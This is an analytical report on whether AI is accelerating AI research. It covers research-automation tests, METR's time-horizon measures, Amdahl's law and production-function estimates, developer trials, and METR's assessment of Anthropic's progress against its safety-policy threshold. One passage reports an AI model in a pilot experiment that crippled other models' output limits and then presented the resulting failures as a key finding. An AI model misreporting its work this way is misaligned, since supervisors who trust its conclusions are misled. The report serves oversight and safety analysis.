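In a third study, the AI also chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports that all five runs of a system built on an ordinary coding agent produced a finished paper with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. The results are encouraging about reliability because Fujimura reports every run instead of selecting the best. They are weaker evidence of quality, because in the experiments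 by Kirgis and colleagues, the most lenient of the AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts of work that experts later rejected.

Judgments from human reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote the paper would be more convincing, but conference review is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

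### Ordinary work at a research organization

Most research work is more modest than inventing a method or writing a conference paper. Epoch AI tested models on some of this everyday work, using its own staff's tasks, and the two best models met an average of 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, partly because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task.

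In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The code had run and the percentages were correct, but a supervisor who read only the conclusion would have learned something false. The models doing the research were also better at proposing research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

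Epoch AI removed one task from the test because the models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. In an earlier trial in February, AI failed every task that researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job. The test has limited bearing on AI companies because Epoch AI studies AI models and doesn't build frontier ones.

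### Why METR finds capability harder to measure

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, puts very different tasks on one scale. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This works only if the tests include enough tasks that the model fails.

There have been few long tasks on which to test AI systems. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Five weeks later, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the consequences in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. Few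 tasks were hard enough to narrow the range, and for many of the longest ones METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

More tasks would help, but they are expensive. If two experts each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before it tests any models. By the time the experts finish, testing newer models may require even longer tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on November 20, 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were still improving exponentially at tasks that a program can check, but they did less well at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none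 of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

It is hard to measure a trend with tasks of this kind. Someone has to read each answer, which limits how many METR can grade, and graders may disagree or raise their standards over time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This could be consistent with none of the evaluations being useful, if the bar is an acceptable attempt and the staff would use only an excellent one.

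### Where the models fall short

The tests differ in what people supplied and in what they compared the models with.

| Test | What people supplied | Standard of comparison | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code, Anthropic | The program, the goal and the checks | A skilled person working four to eight hours | A timer |
| Supervision by a weaker model, Anthropic | The problem and the scoring | Two researchers working about a week | An automatic score |
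| Next step in an investigation, Anthropic | The work up to that point | The step a researcher took | A Claude judge |
| New training method, Owen and Bye | The goal and a baseline | A published invention | Automatic scores, then Epoch AI's researchers |
| Unpublished questions, Kirgis and colleagues | The question | A leading conference's standards | The authors of the original papers |
| Designing evaluations, Newsroom America on METR | A request for an evaluation | What METR's staff would find useful | METR's staff |

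Models did best when people had set the goal and provided an automatic score, and worst when the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer was good. Training methods probably explain part of this. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that can be scored, and a program can check code or a calculation far more easily than a choice of research direction. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

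But the tests can't separate openness from difficulty. The human work used for comparison ranges from a few hours for the least open tasks to months for the most open, and models tend to do worse on longer tasks of any kind. A fairer test of openness would include a fixed-goal task that takes experts months and an open question they can settle in an afternoon.

Carrying out a research idea takes judgment, so the work doesn't divide neatly into people having ideas and models executing them. The agents in the conference experiment began with ideas much like the experts', and the models with access to SDPO had an excellent idea available but still couldn't match its results. Both lacked the judgment to test an idea fairly, notice that a surprising result came from a faulty setup, and recognize when to start again. These decisions arise in the middle of a project, so a person who only sets the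 goal and approves the final report won't be there to make them.

How much this holds back an AI company depends on how much of its research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, as Anthropic's essay suggests, models could do much of the research despite these weaknesses.

### Results that may already be out of date

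Anthropic's figures for training code and next steps stop at Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its later models would probably score higher. The conference experiment used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both companies have released stronger models since. Poor budgeting and forgotten instructions seem more likely to have improved than the agents' other faults, because developers can train against them fairly directly. Signs of better research judgment include METR's results for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI staff's claim that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Codex worked alongside people on those insights, so they don't show that an agent could now finish such a project alone.

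The failures on everyday tasks have lasted longer. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Tests of original research are the hardest to bring up to date. Astra and Fable 5.1 had already learned about SDPO when Epoch AI tested them, and the personas paper is now public, so future models may learn its findings too. Researchers can rerun a coding test on the day a model comes out, but to repeat a test of original research they first have to find another good unpublished result.

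## From the share of work automated to the speed of research

How much automation speeds up research depends on how much less time the automated work now takes and how long everything else still takes. So if Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, that doesn't make the research 26% faster.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers often face this problem with computers, where they can speed up only part of a program. The formula they use is Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

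1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The bottom of the fraction is the new total time as a share of the old: 1 − f for the part that hasn't changed, plus f/s for the part that has.

If a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 26 hours of the work ten times faster, those 26 hours shrink to 2.6. The project then takes 76.6 hours, a speedup of about 1.3. If AI instead makes 90 hours of the work only three times faster, the project takes 40 hours, a speedup of 2.5. The second speedup is larger because AI helps with much more of the project. Even if AI did the 26 hours of work in the first case instantly, the other 74 hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed about 1.35.

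That ceiling doesn't apply to Anthropic as a whole, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Claude leads 26 hours of a 100-hour project and makes that work ten times faster, that 66 hours of closely directed work become twice as fast, and that the other 8 hours don't change. The project then takes 43.6 hours, which is about 2.3 times faster, and more of the saving comes from the directed work than from the work that Claude leads.

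The formula also needs the share of time that the work took before AI sped it up, but Anthropic drew up its task list in July 2026, when Claude was already doing much of the work. If the tasks that Claude leads now take 26 of every 100 hours, and AI has already made them ten times faster, they would have taken 260 hours by hand. Adding the other 74 hours, the project would have taken 334 hours without AI, so the speedup is 3.3 instead of 1.3. We can't tell which figure is right without knowing how long the tasks used to take people, which the index doesn't measure.

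### Where the human time goes

*s* is lower than the speed of the AI itself because people still spend time on work that Claude leads, and more on work where it collaborates. For example, Claude might take 20 minutes to do an analysis that used to take a researcher ten hours, but the researcher might spend half an hour explaining what is needed and an hour and a half checking the result. The task would then take two hours and 20 minutes, which is 4.3 times faster. A model that did its part in two minutes would raise that only to 4.9. When Claude collaborates instead of leading, it may also have to wait for the researcher's decision at each step.

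Anthropic reports running into this limit. As its staff pushed more code, human code review became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Similarly, outside engineering, employees working with Claude came up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company could pursue.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report by Wilmers and colleagues, states that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. In the research organization, there were 19 hours of agent work for every hour of employee work in August, so it isn't surprising that agents have to wait. By Amdahl's law, a model that worked twice as fast would shorten a session with that much waiting by only 10%.

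Idle agents aren't necessarily a problem, though. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An engineer with five agents may get more done than an engineer with one, even if all five are usually waiting.

Automation also creates work. Hochstein draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the 1980s around the automation of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. At Anthropic, according to the Korean summary, the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Amdahl's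 law doesn't account for this new work. In the example where AI cut 100 hours to 40, ten hours of monitoring agents would lower the speedup from 2.5 to 2.

### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law is hard to apply to Anthropic without knowing how people's use of time has changed, so Kwa starts from their output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in an earlier period, which Anthropic gives as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024. The difference between 2024 and 2021–2024 hardly matters, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024. Kwa notes that the figure is an average over contributors, so the median engineer's output may have grown by less.

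To get from code to research, Kwa uses a production function, an equation that economists use to relate what goes into a job to what comes out. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding took half of their time (β = 0.5) and, to be cautious, that AI helps with nothing else. With eight times as much code, researcher uplift, which is a researcher's output with AI divided by their output without it, is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Eight times as much code is three doublings, and each doubling adds about 41% to research output.

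Amdahl's law gives a much lower answer for a similar case. If coding is half the job and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster, and no coding speedup could more than double the overall speed. The answers differ because Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, while the Cobb-Douglas function assumes that researchers can substitute code for some of their other work. When coding was slow, a researcher might have spent a day working out which of six ideas was the most promising and then coded that one. With an agent, the same researcher can code all six and look at the results.

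Anthropic's figures show that the mix did change. If research needed code in a fixed proportion, and researchers wrote only what they needed, the amount of code could at most have doubled along with the research. It grew eightfold, though this doesn't prove that the extra code was useful.

The choice of β matters more than Kwa's headline suggests. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time before AI, 2 if it took exactly a third, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

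### Why substitution hardly changes the answer

Nobody knows how easily code can replace other research work. The two might be strong complements, so that more code is nearly useless without more thinking, or close substitutes, so that a researcher can make up for less thinking by running more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportion, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function, and higher when one can more easily replace the other. At σ = 0, Kwa's formula for uplift becomes Amdahl's law.

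Kwa calculated what each value of σ would imply, given that code output rose eightfold and coding used to be half the job.

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

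In Kwa's model, producing eight times as much code implies almost the same uplift whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If the two are complements (σ = 0.5), researchers cut their coding time to about a third of what it was, so coding must have become 23 times faster. The extra code is worth little to them, but they gain a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes (σ = 2), researchers spend much more of their time coding, so a speedup of less than five times is enough. This smaller speedup gives a similar uplift because code can replace other work.

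They cancel so neatly partly by luck. The effect of σ is smallest when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (*e* squared), and Anthropic's 8-fold growth in code output is close to that. If the growth had been 30-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5 on the grounds that Anthropic's engineers probably aren't coding 23 times faster and probably still spend more than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

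Another version of the model allows AI to help more with low-stakes code, such as a script for a chart, than with high-stakes code, such as the program for a big training run. A count of lines doesn't distinguish between them. In one of Kwa's cases, engineers used to split their coding time equally between the two kinds, and AI has made them 22.6 times faster at low-stakes code but only 2.8 times faster at high-stakes code. The uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 over the splits Kwa finds plausible.

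### From a faster researcher to faster research

An uplift of 2.83 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times faster. That is more useful than having 2.83 times as many researchers, since a bigger team still has to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. But the company's models don't improve 2.83 times faster as a result, because research also needs computing power.

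For the conversion, Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The exponents are a rough judgment. A labor exponent of 0.4 would give a speedup of 1.5, and an exponent of 0.7 would give 2.1.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" producing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because Anthropic was estimating research speedup and Kwa was estimating researcher uplift. Uplift can be above 2 while speedup is below 2, although a speedup of 1.77 isn't very far short of 2.

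A low speedup shouldn't be very reassuring in any case. By Greenblatt's formula, AI doubles the pace of research only when uplift reaches about 3.5, and Kwa thinks that would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Meanwhile, computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the pace of research by 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be going 5.1 times faster, but AI's labor would have only just doubled its pace. A threshold that counts only AI's labor could therefore be crossed after every other warning sign has appeared.

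### Whether the extra code is worth having

Kwa's analysis treats a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to a line from before 2025. The main objections concern this assumption.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same work. Kwa estimates that ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial of AI tools wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Adjusting for this would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08, which puts the claim of more than 2 in doubt.

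Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. This is a good argument about the growth since late 2025, but it doesn't rule out wordiness as the cause of the first 2.5-fold increase. If that whole increase were padding, the real increase would be 3.2-fold and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8.

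Counting commits instead of lines avoids the problem of wordy code. According to the Korean summary, commits per engineer have grown to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. That fits Kwa's view, although agents may commit their work in smaller pieces than people do.

The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one check, which nobody would have done by hand. Kwa argues that even such code must have some value if people spend their time sensibly. Suppose a viewer for experiment results would take 25 hours to write by hand and takes one hour with an agent. An engineer should build it only if it is worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, which is 4% of the value of 25 hours. With a lower limit of 4%, most of the extra lines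 could still contribute very little.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code after they started using them. Engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code that people had written. That suggests the extra code isn't mostly faulty, but unimportant code can also survive for a long time because nobody bothers to remove it. The engineers who adopted agents early may also have been those with the most code to write.

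Some useful code doesn't advance research. The 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 made Anthropic's service more reliable for customers, which doesn't by itself produce a better model. Kwa concedes that the effect on research will be smaller if the gains are concentrated in jobs outside research.

All the formulas assume that researchers divide their time to advance research as much as possible. People may instead write code because agents make it fun or convenient, or because their organization encourages it. Kwa accepts this objection more readily than the others and expects the problem to grow as AI makes coding easier. The objection is serious because the model uses people's choice to write extra code as evidence that the code is valuable.

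Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR doubt the argument as a whole. Nate Rush finds it plausible that AI has doubled what a researcher produces, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush calculates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times more productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a research speedup of about 1.7. An uplift range of roughly 1.5 to 3 seems to account better for the objections. Since that range extends on both sides of 2, the eightfold figure alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's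 researchers had passed a factor of 2.

### What employees estimate

Anthropic's staff estimated a larger effect. In the March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median estimate was about 4 times for working with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded the extra tools and charts that people make because AI has made them easy to make. Anthropic still discounts the answers somewhat, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

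Taken literally, a fourfold increase in productivity is a very large claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour without burning out. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 2.1 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling. The true productivity gain was probably less than fourfold, or labor matters less to progress than the formula assumes.

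By October, the self-estimates were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff, voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR cited the polls in its November assessment of Anthropic but treated them as very loose evidence. Voters on Slack can see how their colleagues voted, enthusiasts may be more likely to respond, and a few very high answers can pull up an average.

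An uplift of 12 would make research nearly four times faster by Greenblatt's formula, about double the speedup that METR estimated from other evidence. But the people who voted may still have been right about their own experience. Someone who codes an experiment in an hour instead of two days is more than 12 times faster at that task. If the task was a third of their job and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of less than 1.5 times.

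Survey questions often mix up speed and value. An engineer who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten is ten times faster, but the value of their work has hardly changed if nobody needed the dashboard. METR (2026) tried to separate the two in a survey of technical staff, defining value by what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Kwa reports that the engineers and researchers in a METR survey put their own uplift at around 2 on average, well below the figures from either of Anthropic's polls.

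### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR had good reason to be careful with such estimates. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

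One participant described how this can happen in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. While a prompt was running, the developer would look at Facebook or X and stay there long after the model had finished. The developer also spent time repeatedly cleaning up the same small violations of coding conventions. The developer was more disciplined during the trial, so the account doesn't fully explain METR's result. But it suggests that the lost time is easy to overlook because waiting and tidying up feel like less effort than writing code, even when they take longer.

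The result is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, because the models were far weaker than those of late 2026 and developers had less practice with them. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

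METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

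Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3.8 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time by 35%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, METR measures a saving of 5%.

Developers in this kind of trial also can't easily say how long each task took, because they often work on something else while an agent is busy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless describes the newer models as causing material acceleration. The raw results are also compatible with no effect, so that conclusion rests partly on what developers told METR and on how reluctant they were to give up AI.

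METR (2026) tried a cheaper way to estimate time savings, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A judge model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimated times without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent.

These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, and some of those tasks may not have been worth doing by hand. If these tasks had taken up a third of someone's working time before AI, even the 13-fold time saving would have made that person only about 1.4 times faster overall.

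## METR's outside assessment of how much faster Anthropic's progress has become

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangerous developments the company watches for and how it will respond to them. One of its thresholds is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

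*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) divides the July 2026 version of the threshold into two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

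This definition compares the present with the past, but another common comparison is with how fast progress would be now without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) uses the second comparison when it describes Anthropic's position in August, which was that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, but would gain 12 without AI because the company has also been hiring faster. Progress is then twice as fast as it was, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

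### Anthropic's statements before the assessment

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier. METR criticized the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no", up to about one in six of the whole staff could still disagree.

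METR still accepted the report's conclusion because evidence from after Claude Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published.

In April, Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, even though its new model, Mythos Preview, had scored far above the previous trend. The company interviewed the people behind the advance and wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research". Staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift.

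This estimate gives labor a very small role. If doubling the speed of research takes a 40-fold uplift, the labor exponent is about 0.19, compared with 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula. A fourfold uplift makes research 1.3 times as fast with the lower exponent and 2.1 times as fast with Greenblatt's. It therefore depends largely on the exponent whether Anthropic was far from its threshold in April or already at it.

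In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR later read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

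METR's argument is stronger. No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would have assumed that Anthropic had a larger margin. Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that almost all of its 186 pages contained new material, some of it alarming, that the company had no obligation to disclose.

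By early November, Anthropic's position had changed. In its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment the same week, on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time over that period, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

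METR called its access unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says this access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each area of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on the company for many of the scores it analyzed.

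Scores from unreleased models affected the result. They make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up, with the same pace of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can make that argument.

### How the capabilities index measures pace

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model because no single benchmark can show a long trend. Early models score close to zero on a hard test, and later models score close to the maximum on an easy one.

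The calculation resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. On this curve, going from 95% to 98% on a benchmark takes about as large a rise in capability as going from 50% to 72%. The index can continue to rise after models master the older tests, provided that some models have taken both the older tests and the newer ones.

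Anthropic includes internal benchmarks in its version, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those that Epoch AI publishes.

To estimate how much progress has sped up, a researcher plots each model's capability against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. If capability rises by b₁ points a year before the break and b₂ points a year after it, the acceleration is b₂ / b₁. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of LessWrong posts that includes new versions of METR's graph, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean the earlier slope was about 15 points a year.

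The result can depend heavily on where the break goes. In April, Anthropic calculated that growth had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, growth had accelerated by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview's very high score. METR's estimate is much less sensitive to any one model because METR had about six more months of data than Anthropic had in April.

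Epoch AI had run into a similar problem when it studied the whole industry. Two separate trends fitted three of its four measures best, a faster one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and a slower one for other models. Several other curves fitted any single measure almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

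### What METR found

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives its estimates as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
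| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in twelve months as it would previously have made in nearly two years. But the index alone doesn't establish a doubling. There is about a two in five chance that the true figure is above 2, if the confidence interval is a rough guide to the odds. The interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis, and the second row of the table shows that the choice of analysis matters at least as much. METR's overall judgment is slightly higher than its main estimate because it also draws on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

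METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding the rivals would distort the comparison. The acceleration would be closer to 1.4 if the first explanation is right, and near 1.9 if the second is. Tests that no developer could have trained for would help decide between them, but only if someone also ran them on the older models.

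The judgment of about 2 wasn't unanimous; Brinsa attributes it to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Wishful thinking therefore seems a less likely source of error.

### A single jump or a late start

Even if the index rose twice as fast, the rise might not have been steady. dprkay excluded Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that the data also fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. With an old rate of 15 points a year, the steeper slope would add about 25 points, and a jump of four points or so would account for the rest of the year's rise. This matters for forecasts because a company can't repeat a one-time jump just by continuing to work at the same pace. But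 1.63 is still a large acceleration, and dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone.

dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models on the graph have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. They may be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

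The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more serious challenge to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had found that the best score on the public index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, that speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup in 2024, but their scores began to climb about twice as fast in late 2025.

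Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to cause it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, since Anthropic could just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

This explanation fits the public scores well, and it would account for the slow baseline that makes Anthropic's recent progress look so fast. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should increase again as the assistants improve, and other developers with comparable agents should be speeding up too. One year of data from one company is too little to tell which explanation is right.

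METR had evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, including how much computing power Anthropic had put into each area of training, which should have made a large change in reinforcement learning visible. METR also accepts part of nostalgebraist's argument, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its claim about AI applies mainly to the later months.

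### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. With data on computing power and headcount, METR could reach this estimate partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic was buying more chips and hiring more people during the earlier period too, so the rate of progress then already included the effect of that growth. Computing power and headcount can explain the acceleration only if they began to grow faster.

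Training compute would have to grow far faster than before to double the pace of progress by itself. The index rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose that training compute used to grow fourfold every year and supplied half of the progress. To double the overall pace, it would have to supply three times as much progress as before, which means growing 64-fold in a year (4 × 4 × 4). An analyst with the company's records would notice growth like that. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and this is probably the most secure part of METR's attribution.

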